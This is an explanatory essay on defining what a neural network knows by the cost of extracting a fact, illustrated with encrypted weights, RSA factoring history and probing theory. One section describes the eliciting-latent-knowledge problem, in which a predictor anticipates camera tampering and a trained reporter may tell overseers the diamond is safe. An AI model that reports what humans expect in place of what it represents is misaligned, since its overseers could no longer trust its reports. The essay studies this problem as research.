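# Does a network know what it stores in a form nobody can decode? Hidden information and knowledge defined by the cost of extraction

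## What a network stores, what it knows, and the definition by cost

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does some task well, and they are then saved in a file that anyone can copy. Suppose Anna and Ben have copies of the same file. Anna can extract the name of a town from it correctly every time, while Ben, after a month of trying, does no better than guessing. Anna may have a decryption key, a cleverer method, or a much bigger computer. Does the network know the name of the town?

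One proposal for settling such questions is to ask how much work it takes to extract the fact. Anna and Ben would then get different answers about the same file. Whether this makes the proposal a bad one depends a good deal on cases from cryptography in which the weights determine a fact, but nobody can extract it without the right secret.

A network's weights stay the same from one use to the next. When the network processes an input, such as a photograph or a question, each layer in turn multiplies and adds to produce a new list of numbers for that input, called its activations. Someone looking for a fact can examine the weights, the activations, or only the network's final output.

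### Facts a model has worked out but does not report

AI safety researchers want a definition of a model's knowledge mainly because of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the building's machinery, which is too complex for the owner to follow. The system includes a predictor that takes what the camera shows now and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The owner watches the predicted video and approves plans that end with the diamond on its pedestal. A video can end that way because a robber failed or because somebody tampered with the camera, and the two videos look alike. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. It therefore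 seems natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, although it has no output for reporting it.

The obvious remedy is to train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions about the room from the predictor's internal state. People can supply the right answers only for scenes they understand, so the training has to use those scenes. Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's representation of the room into human terms, and the other answers with what a person would conclude from the video. They agree on the training scenes, but when the tampering would fool a human viewer, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues found no assurance that training would produce the first reporter.

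In 2020, Christiano called facts of this kind *inaccessible information*. He counted information as accessible if the questioner can check it, or if the simplest model that outputs something checkable also outputs it. What Alice will say next is accessible, but what she is thinking may not be, even when a model predicts her words using a detailed model of her thoughts, because turning that inner model into an answer takes extra machinery that predicting her words doesn't require. Likewise, I can check the figure on my bank statement more easily than how much money I really have. Accessibility was already a matter of degree in this account, since some things are harder to check than others, and it depended on who was checking.

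### Two definitions that go wrong

The simplest definition, that a network knows whatever its weights determine, is too broad. It counts Anna's town as known, but if the network stores a 600-digit number, it also counts that number's prime factors, which nobody may ever be able to work out. The same problem arises with people, and philosophers call it logical omniscience. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a person can know the rules perfectly well without knowing whether White can.

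The word "determine" can also mislead if one may choose the decoding rule afterwards. For any file and any message of the same length, some string yields the message when added to the file. The file and the string together then determine the message, but all the information about the message came from the string.

The other extreme is to say that a network knows only what it outputs when asked. This definition fails for the predictor in the vault, which outputs video and takes no questions, and it also seems too strict for language models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions (who wrote a book, who is married to whom) and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a linear classifier on a separate set of about 2,000 questions to judge, from a model's activations, whether a proposed answer was correct.

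For 56% of the test questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand. In 9% of the questions, the classifier then ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Some of this may be luck, since a classifier ranking a short list will sometimes put the right entry first by chance. The overall gap is harder to attribute to luck. Gekhman and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. By that measure, the activations yielded on average 40% more knowledge than the best score computed from the models' output probabilities, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma.

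Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* uses a more careful output test. It counts a model as knowing a fact if the model answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions, so a model that knows that A is B can say what A is and what B is. It uses a separate term, encoding, for when a model can reproduce a fact in the kind of text it trained on. This usefully separates storage from knowledge, but both tests depend only on output, and the vault's predictor would still fail them.

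### Knowledge by cost

The cost-based definition takes a middle course and counts a fact as known if somebody can extract it from the network with reasonable effort. An *elicitor* is the person trying to extract the fact, together with their computing power, methods, access and other knowledge. The *elicitation cost* is the effort and resources that elicitor needs to get reliable answers about the fact from the network.

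> A network N knows a fact p, for an elicitor E and a budget B, if E can get reliable answers about p from N at a cost that is at most B and clearly less than E's cost of learning p without N.

The elicitation cost is c(E, N, p), and the cost of finding out p without the network is c₀(E, p). The two clauses are c(E, N, p) ≤ B and c(E, N, p) ≪ c₀(E, p).

Elicitation is reliable only if the elicitor uses one method on many questions without having the answers beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could build "Paris" into their method and produce "Paris" with no effort. *MechELK* (2026), a framework for finding latent knowledge in language models, omits this requirement from its definition. Under that definition, a model has latent knowledge of an answer if a linear function of the activations at some layer (a weighted sum of them) is higher for the right answer than for every other candidate.

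Read literally, that is nearly always true. The activations in a language model typically have thousands of dimensions. Ten candidate answers make ten points in that space, and unless the points are specially arranged, each of them has some weighted sum of the activations that ranks it first. This holds for wrong answers as well as the right one, even in an untrained network. The solution is to choose the function before looking at the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues did this by training their classifier on other facts.

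The second clause prevents the elicitor from supplying the fact. An elicitor whose methods include further training could teach a randomly initialised network the capitals of Europe, then ask for the capital of France and get "Paris", all well within budget. Without the second clause, the network would count as having known the answer before that training. The elicitor could also attach a large second network to the activations and use it to work out the answer.

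In practice it is not so easy to see which of the two has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look exactly alike before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), and that in both cases accuracy can rise with more data. So they count how much information the fine-tuning puts in. Feed the model its n training examples one by one. Before each update, record how badly the model predicted the correct label, as a number of bits, and add these up. Then subtract n times the average number of bits that the finished model still needs for a fresh example:

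> EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose the labels are yes or no, so a model that is guessing has a loss of one bit per label. If it catches on after two examples and is right with certainty from then on, its total loss is two bits and its final loss is zero, so the EDL is two bits. If the labels are coin flips, its loss is one bit per label throughout. Subtracting the final loss from the loss on each label leaves an EDL of zero, because there was nothing to learn. If the model needs thousands of examples before its guesses improve, the EDL is thousands of bits, and the training is better described as "teaching".

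Two bits can be enough when a model already has the ability a task requires and only has to learn what kind of reply to give. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. A model that can already do the arithmetic needs only one worked example to show it which kind of reply the task calls for.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that applies this measure to several families of language models, reports that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. It reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance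 gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. These figures are upper bounds on what elicitation requires, since someone may find a method that needs less information or fewer parameters. Still, they suggest that "clearly less" in the second clause often marks a wide gap between eliciting and teaching, not an arbitrary cutoff on a continuum.

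The cost of extraction can be measured in several ways, which need not agree. A 128-bit key contains very little information, but searching for it may take more computing than anyone will ever have.

### An early version in the Codex paper

The alignment appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, contains something close to both clauses. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples, and found that it wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs. The gap was wider for larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers wanted to say that the model was *capable* of writing better code, so they had to explain what "capable" meant.

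They proposed that a model is capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they gave two sufficient conditions. One is that somebody can bring the task out by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by surgery on the model, or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The limit on data is a budget. The proviso about new capabilities serves the same purpose as the second clause, but its wording is circular because applying it requires already knowing which capabilities are latent. The comparison with pre-training data makes the condition usable, because the amount of data can be measured.

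Under the other condition, a model is also capable of X if it is capable of some task Y that we know requires X. The evidence is the model's success at Y, and nobody extracts anything. This suggests a rival, the *use-based definition*, on which a network knows a fact if its own computation depends on that fact to do its task well. The intuition about the vault's predictor rests on the same idea, as do several of the informal criteria for knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list in place of a formal definition.

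### Why the answer depends on the elicitor

The cost-based definition refers to an elicitor but specifies almost nothing about it. The elicitor could have the computing power of a laptop or of a data centre. Its method can also vary. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge only relative to a way of scoring answers, and the excess description length changes with the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature".

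Elicitors also differ in their access to the network. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see the outputs, while with white-box access they can read every weight. Some also have side information, meaning anything useful besides the network itself, such as a decryption key, a record of the training, or the secret behind a backdoor (a planted way to change a model's output).

The date also matters, because better methods can bring out latent capabilities even if the weights haven't changed. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes done this long after a model's release.

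Under this definition, whether a network knows a fact can depend on who is trying to extract it, even if the network, the fact and the budget stay the same. If extracting the name of the town costs Anna five dollars and would cost Ben a trillion, then at any budget in between, the network knows the name for Anna but not for Ben. We can call this *elicitor-relativity*. It requires no assumption about cryptography, only two elicitors whose costs fall on either side of the budget. A larger budget could cover Ben's cost too, but removing the relativity altogether would take a budget above every possible elicitor's cost, which leads back towards the definition on which a network knows whatever its weights determine.

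The second clause also makes the definition relative to the person asking, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose Carla has lived in the town all her life. She can give its name without the network at no cost, so by this definition the network does not know the name for Carla, which is absurd. One fix is to use what the cost would be if she did not already know the name.

The patch does not help when elicitors differ in computing power. Suppose a network stores the two prime factors of a huge public number. For an ordinary elicitor, the network knows the factors, because reading them off is easy and factoring the number is infeasible. An elicitor with unlimited computing power could factor the number without the network, so for that elicitor the network knows practically nothing. More power makes a network easier to read but also easier to do without, so a stronger elicitor will not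 always find more knowledge in the same network.

### Bounded and unbounded elicitors

Cryptographers usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, a standard that does not change as hardware improves. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or cube of the key's length. Trying every key does not run in polynomial time, because a k-bit key has 2ᵏ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. A *bounded* elicitor is limited to feasible computation in this sense. An *unbounded* elicitor is an idealisation with no limit on computation, useful for asking what the file contains, whether or not anyone could extract it.

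What each can tell apart is easiest to see with a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use it to argue that information depends on the observer. Take a test D that looks at a string and outputs 1 for "came from the generator". Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on strings from G and how often it does so on truly random ones:

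> | Pr[D(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[D(random) = 1] |

G is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of the seed length. The two kinds of string are then *computationally indistinguishable*. Much of modern cryptography relies on the conjecture that such generators exist.

An unbounded elicitor can distinguish G's outputs from random strings. With a 10-bit seed and 20-bit outputs, G can produce at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. The elicitor can list them all and check whether a given string is on the list, where a truly random string will appear less than once in a thousand times. Anyone can do this with a 10-bit seed, but with a 128-bit seed the list still exists and is too long for anyone to write down. To an unbounded observer, a string from the 128-bit generator contains at most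 128 bits of information, however long it is, while to a bounded observer without the seed it looks entirely random.

Two distributions can also be so close that more computing doesn't help to tell them apart. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads with probability ½ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Given a single toss, even the best possible test with unlimited computing has an advantage of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the coins are *statistically indistinguishable* on that evidence. Telling them apart reliably would take more tosses, about 2²⁰⁰.

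The two cases look the same to Ben, who has only his copy of the file. If files from networks trained on different town names are statistically indistinguishable, the file alone does not contain the name, and no future computer could recover it from the file. If they are only computationally indistinguishable, the file may fully determine the name, but Ben would need Anna's key or an impossible amount of time to extract it.

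## An encrypted fact, with its key, without it, and after the code is broken

Suppose the town is Dover, and a programmer writes the sentence "The town is Dover" into the weights of a network that plans train journeys. The programmer makes four versions of the weights file, which differ only in how they store this sentence.

In the *plain file*, a row of weights holds the sentence as numbers, with 1 for A, 2 for B and so on, and the network looks it up whenever somebody asks for a train to "the town". The *self-decrypting file* holds the encrypted sentence, its key, and a circuit that decrypts the sentence whenever the network needs it. The *locked file* holds an encrypted sentence without its key, which is on a memory stick in Anna's drawer. For the *pad file*, the programmer encrypted the sentence with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, and then burned the only copy of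 the key.

Anna has never read the sentence. Ben has copies of all four files.

### When the key is in the file

Ben can read the plain file in minutes, either by looking for a row of weights that spells something or by asking the network for a train to the town and seeing where it directs him.

The self-decrypting file takes Ben longer. The weights that store the sentence look like random numbers, but he can read it without breaking the encryption by asking for a train to the town and recording the activations while the network runs. The sentence appears in ordinary letter codes just after the decrypting circuit, because the rest of the network needs it in that form to plan the journey. He could also find the key among the weights and decrypt the sentence himself.

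Either way, Ben may spend weeks finding the right place among billions of numbers. By the polynomial-time standard, this is as feasible as reading the plain file, so only a budget in hours or dollars distinguishes the two. With black-box access, he can still ask for a train and get one to Dover, if he thinks to ask. If the network decrypted the sentence only in response to some rare input, he might never find that input.

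### When Anna has the key

The locked file uses public-key encryption, which Gardner introduced to readers of *Scientific American* in August 1977 in *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In a public-key system, anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed the idea, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a way to do it with prime numbers. Their system is called RSA, after their initials.

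In a very small version, the receiver chooses two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, say 3. To encrypt the letter D, which is number 4, the sender raises 4 to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4³ is 64, the remainder is 31. To decrypt 31, the receiver raises it to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The power is 27,512,614,111, and the remainder is 4.

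The private exponent, 7, is calculated from the primes 3 and 11. Multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, must give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 3 × 7 = 21 does. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the private exponent. Nobody has publicly shown a way to factor the product of two primes of about 300 digits each in a reasonable time.

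Cryptographers call this bare version "textbook RSA", and it would not hide the town from Ben. The programmer left a copy of the public key in the file, so Ben can take a list of the world's towns, encrypt "The town is Aachen", "The town is Aarhus" and so on, and stop when the result matches the stored ciphertext. He can't feasibly work back from the ciphertext, but he can check a guess in a fraction of a second, and there are few enough towns to try them all. Practical systems therefore mix fresh random digits into the message before encrypting it. The same sentence then produces a different ciphertext each time, and Ben would have to guess the random digits too. Suppose the programmer did this, with a product of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

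Anna can now read the sentence in under a second, and Ben can't read it. An elicitor with unlimited computing power could factor the public number, compute the private exponent and get the same sentence as Anna. The public key determines the primes and the private exponent, so there is only one sentence to recover and nobody has to choose a decoding rule afterwards.

Even an unbounded elicitor would need the file to work out which town the programmer chose, whereas it could factor a public number without the file. By the cost-based definition, the network therefore knows the town's name relative to Anna and the unbounded elicitor, but not relative to Ben.

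The network itself cannot plan a journey to Dover. It could send the ciphertext to somebody else, and if it had a decrypting circuit and Anna typed in her key, it could use the sentence for as long as the key stayed in its activations. Copying the key from Anna's drawer into the weights would turn the locked file into a self-decrypting one without changing the stored ciphertext. Ben could then read the sentence, and the network could use it. The cost-based and use-based definitions therefore give the same answer for Ben about both files. They give different answers for Anna about the locked file, because the network knows the town's name by the cost-based definition but cannot use it to plan a journey there.

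### When nobody has the key

A one-time pad shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by its own random amount. Gardner suggested using a spinner to choose the shifts. If the spinner gives 16, 7, 1, 23 and 12 for DOVER, D moves 16 places to T and O moves 7 places to V. Letters that pass Z continue from A, so the whole name becomes TVWBD. Anyone with the list of shifts can reverse them.

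Without the list, TVWBD could be anything. If the shifts had been 4, 21, 5, 19 and 11, the same ciphertext would have come from PARIS. For each of the 26⁵ = 11,881,376 strings of five letters, exactly one list of shifts turns it into TVWBD, and the spinner makes all lists equally likely:

> Pr[TVWBD | DOVER] = Pr[TVWBD | PARIS] = 1/26⁵

If Ben thought Dover twice as likely as Paris before he saw the ciphertext, he should still think so afterwards. He learns that the name has five letters, which rules out Bath, but the programmer could have prevented that by padding every name to the same length. More computing doesn't help, because an unbounded elicitor could list all 11,881,376 candidates, as Ben could on a laptop, but the ciphertext would give it no reason to prefer one of them.

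The locked file and the pad file both look random to Ben, but only the locked file determines the sentence. The pad file alone isn't enough to recover the sentence, or even to favor one town over another whose name is the same length. This is so even though the sentence helped cause the weights in the pad file, since a different town with the same shifts would have left different letters.

Anyone who had kept a copy of the pad could read the name at once. Even then, it would be odd to say that the file alone contains the name. The pad's list of shifts and the ciphertext are each random by themselves, and the name comes from combining them, so there is no more reason to say that the file contains it than that the pad does.

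One-time pads are rare because the key has to be as long as all the messages it encrypts. A pseudorandom generator can instead stretch a 128-bit seed into a long list of shifts, but then there are only 2¹²⁸ possible lists. If the message is a page of English, almost certainly only one of them produces readable text, and an unbounded elicitor could find it by trying them all. If the message is a single five-letter name, many seeds would produce DOVER and many others PARIS, so the elicitor still couldn't tell which town was meant. Whether a file determines a fact can therefore depend on how long the message is relative to the key.

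| File | Unbounded elicitor | Ben, who is bounded and has no key | Holder of the key | Can the network act on the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reads it | Reads it | Needs no key | Yes |
| Self-decrypting | Reads it | Reads it, after some searching | Reads it | Yes |
| Locked | Reads it | Cannot read it | Reads it | Not without the key |
| Pad | Learns only the length | Learns only the length | No such person | No |

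### The message in *Scientific American*

Ben's failure with the locked file may not be permanent. Gardner's column contained a ciphertext whose history shows how such a verdict can change.

The MIT group had encrypted an English sentence with textbook RSA and offered $100 to the first reader who could decrypt it. The public exponent was 9,007, and the public number, which later became known as RSA-129, had 129 digits (426 bits). Rivest estimated that factoring even a slightly smaller number, of 125 or 126 digits, would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day. Gardner added that Rivest and his colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would ever discover a fast method, but had no proof.

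Atkins, Graff and colleagues decrypted the sentence 17 years later and used it as the title of their account, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. (An ossifrage is a bearded vulture.) In August 1993 they asked for volunteers on the internet, and about 600 people lent them spare time on more than 1,600 machines, from PCs to Cray supercomputers. One company ran the program on a couple of fax machines.

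They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the public number. In the small example with 33, 7² = 49 leaves a remainder of 16, which is 4². So 33 divides 7² − 4², which equals (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), and these are the factors 3 and 11. Such a pair is too hard to find by chance for a 129-digit number, so the method builds one. It collects many numbers whose squares leave remainders that split easily into small primes, then multiplies together a selection of those remainders in which every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square.

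The volunteers collected 8.4 million of these partial results in less than 220 days. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to work out which ones to combine. A finished pair has an even chance of giving the factors, and the first three failed. The fourth, on April 2, 1994, split the number into a 64-digit prime and a 65-digit prime. The solvers used these primes to compute the private exponent and decrypt the message. Anyone could confirm the answer by encrypting it again with the public key.

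Atkins and colleagues estimated the whole effort at 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years. A mips-year is the work a computer does in one year at a million instructions per second.

Suppose somebody had stored the ciphertext and the public number in a network's weights in 1977. By the cost-based definition, with a budget of, say, a year's work on 2,000 workstations, the network would have known the sentence in 1977 only for people with the private key. By 1994 it would also have known it for a group of volunteers without the key, even though its weights had not changed.

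Today anyone can look up the sentence. As with Carla, who already knew the name of her own town, the relevant measure is how much work someone without the published answer would need to do to extract it.

### Cheaper machines and better methods

Decrypting the message became feasible because computers had become faster and more plentiful, and mathematicians had found better ways to factor large numbers. Atkins and colleagues revisited the 1977 estimate to separate the effects of these two changes.

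Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second. In 40 quadrillion years, that machine could do about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. In 1994 Rivest no longer remembered where the 40 quadrillion figure came from. The solvers guessed that he had used a method by John Pollard, which needs about a tenth as many multiplications, and had miscounted the zeros. The right answer would then have been 4 quadrillion years.

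The same imaginary machine, running a newer algorithm called the elliptic curve method, would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 after 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or two months. This is 240 quadrillion times faster than the original estimate, and all of the gain comes from better methods.

Real machines were much slower than that. A good 1994 workstation would have needed well over 15,000 years with the elliptic curve method and about 120 years with the quadratic sieve, so breaking the code took many volunteers as well as a new algorithm.

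The two kinds of progress also differ in how far ahead anyone can see them coming. For a given method, the cost of a larger number is fairly predictable. The running time of the quadratic sieve on a number n grows roughly as

> L(n) = exp((1 + o(1)) · √(log n · log log n))

where o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Starting from the time a 120-digit number had taken, and ignoring the correction, this formula gives about 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, at the low end of what it actually took. No similar formula could have told Rivest in 1977 which algorithms people would invent. Atkins and colleagues drew the lesson for themselves and declined to make any firm prediction about 512-bit numbers, which many people were using as keys at the time.

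The solvers of RSA-129 suspected that it would be the last big number to fall to the quadratic sieve, because a newer method, the number field sieve, was overtaking it. Yet in July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs a form of the quadratic sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), factored a 512-bit number. By the solvers' formula, this takes about 92 times as much work as RSA-129. Cheap computing made that much work possible with the older method.

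The factoring records of 2026 are mostly of this kind. The previous record was RSA-250, a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring it with the number field sieve took about 2,700 core-years, spread over tens of thousands of machines. A core-year is one processor core working for a year. The next number on the list, RSA-260, has 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

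Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, found the factors of RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. He used the number field sieve too, but moved the heavy parts of an existing open-source program onto GPUs. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped write and tune the code. The calculation took two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, which would cost some $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed. He estimated that he had made sieving, by far the largest part of the work, about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known programs, and stressed that he had not found a new mathematical attack. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, summarizes Lu's technical write-up.

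Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored a number with 34 more bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes and credits Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is more than twice Lu's total GPU time. The cost in dollars is harder to say because the run used idle GPUs, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes. Someone who had to rent them would have paid much more, so the elicitation cost in dollars depends on the elicitor, even with the same method and chips.

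Lu's saving came from a program that made good use of chips already on the market, so the "price" includes engineering as well as hardware. AI agents make this sort of engineering cheaper, and they have also begun to improve the methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an attack that is not very practical yet but greatly reduces the computing needed to break textbook RSA, the version without random digits.

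Breaking Anna's 2,048-bit key would still take far too much computation. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on the system, estimates that factoring a number that size with the number field sieve would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. Since RSA-896 takes 30 GPU-years, Anna's key would take about a trillion. Another tenfold reduction like Lu's would leave a hundred billion. Such reductions alone will not let Ben open the locked file any time soon, but a new method might.

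Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers in polynomial time on a big enough quantum computer, but nobody has built one yet. The largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored by the algorithm on actual hardware is 21. An elicitor who had a big enough quantum computer could read the locked file without discovering a new method.

A method can also exist without most people knowing about it. In the autumn of 2026 there were rumours that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor large numbers. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published algorithm and no demonstration on a real key as of November 28. If one laboratory did have such a method and kept it secret, then by the cost-based definition the network in the locked file would know the name of the town relative to that laboratory. Ben could not learn this from the file or from his own failure to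 read it.

This history makes hardly any difference under the cryptographers' own standard of feasibility. The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve are much faster than Pollard's method, but their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. So if "bounded" means polynomial time on an ordinary computer, the published methods left factoring as infeasible in September 2026 as it was in 1977. The standard concerns growth as keys get longer, and strictly speaking it doesn't apply to a single 129-digit number. A network is likewise a single file with keys of a definite length. Deciding whether it knows a fact for somebody today requires a budget in dollars or machine time, and an answer based on such a budget can go out of date.

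### Whether the message was there in 1977

Did the ciphertext in *Scientific American* come to contain the message in 1994, or did it only become readable?

It seems more natural to say that the message was there in 1977 and became readable in 1994. The printed digits had not changed, and it was already true in 1977 that raising them to the right power and taking the remainder would give the sentence about the ossifrage. Any other team that factored the number would have got the same words. If the message only came to be there in 1994, then decoding it changed the contents of every old copy of the magazine.

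However, in another legitimate sense of "information", the ciphertext contained none for the public before 1994. On an observer-relative measure like that of Finzi and colleagues, the information in it did increase. Philosophers call this kind of change a *Cambridge change*. For example, when a woman's sister has a child, the woman becomes an aunt, although nothing need have happened to her.

The two answers are compatible if "contain" can mean either what the ciphertext determines, which has been the same since 1977, or what a given person can extract from it, which has changed. This distinction matters because the locked file may become readable one day, but the pad file never will from its weights alone. Describing both as "containing nothing readable" would miss this difference.

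Under the first answer, an inspector who finds nothing in a network should report that present methods found nothing. Somebody may have kept a copy of the weights, and a later inspector with a better algorithm might extract the information they determine. Under the second answer, which equates what a network contains or knows with what people can extract, a network can gain knowledge while it sits on a disk and nobody trains it. This sounds strange, but a woman also becomes an aunt when her sibling has a child, without any change in herself. In practice, the two answers lead to similar reports, because under the second, a statement that a network doesn't know how to do something dangerous would need a date and a list of the methods people had tried.

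The dependence on the date is one more case of elicitor-relativity, so the definition doesn't need the date as an extra ingredient. For an elicitor with the algorithms and machines of 1977, the message is as hard to extract now as it was then. By 1994 there were new elicitors who could extract it. "The network knows it now" is short for "the network knows it for somebody around now".

None of this gives the network any new ability. A journey planner with the 1977 ciphertext in its weights would have planned the same journeys in 1995 as in 1993. A more capable network, one that could write and run programs, might try to decrypt the ciphertext, but it would need as much computation as anyone else. If its weights were the locked file, it could search a copy of them, find the ciphertext and identify it as RSA, but it still couldn't book the train to Dover without Anna's key.

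## The same activations read by a weak and a strong probe

Two people can disagree about what a network stores, even when nobody has encrypted anything, because they read it with different tools. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some fact from a larger network's activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained one to judge answers.

Suppose the fact is a word's part of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love trains". The researcher runs a language model on sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, records the activations at each word, and trains the probe to predict the word's label from them. If the probe also labels words correctly in new sentences, the researcher may conclude that the activations encode parts of speech.

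A powerful probe makes this conclusion doubtful, because the probe may have learned enough grammar from the labelled examples to work out the parts of speech by itself. Many researchers therefore prefer a *linear* probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complicated.

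### Why an ideal probe learns nothing about the network

The argument uses Shannon information, which counts in bits how much one thing helps in predicting another. A prediction that gives probability p to what actually happens has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and none for certainty. The entropy H(T) is the lowest average loss anyone could achieve in predicting the label T without seeing the activations R, and H(T | R) is the lowest average loss after seeing them. The mutual information is the difference:

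> I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

No real probe can have an average loss below H(T | R), so every real probe underestimates the information, and the one with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, a representation encoding the grammar is no different from a probe learning it.

Pimentel and colleagues then used the argument to criticize probing. By the *data-processing inequality*, computing something from a sentence cannot add Shannon information about its grammar, so no layer of the network can hold more information about parts of speech than the raw sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the sentence can be recovered from the activations, so every layer holds exactly as much of this information as the sentence. We can know this without running the network. An ideal probe would only measure how far sentences determine parts of speech, which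 is a fact about the language.

Real probes gave results that would be impossible for ideal ones. Pimentel and colleagues probed a multilingual version of the language model BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They also probed fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT's activations had an average loss of 0.36 bits per word, while the best probe on fastText had a loss of only 0.23. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In principle, one can recover the word from BERT's activations and look up its fastText numbers, so the activations cannot hold less information than those numbers. The probes had failed to learn the lookup from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

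### Information for a limited predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed such a measure. They replaced the best possible predictor with the best one from a chosen set V, the *predictive family*. V might contain all linear probes, or all neural networks of a certain size. Each rule f in V takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The symbol ∅ means that the rule gets no input. The *V-entropy* is then the lowest average loss that rules in V can reach or approach:

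> H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]
>
> H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

The *V-information* from X to Y is the reduction in loss that X makes possible:

> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The one condition on V is that a predictor may always ignore the input, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with bell-shaped errors of fixed width, V-information is proportional to the R² of a regression.

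The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information, so computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA. Let X be the encrypted message, Y its topic, t the decryption procedure, and V a family of ordinary language-processing programs. Then

> I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

although the Shannon information is the same before and after decryption. The decrypting circuit in the self-decrypting file creates usable information in the same way.

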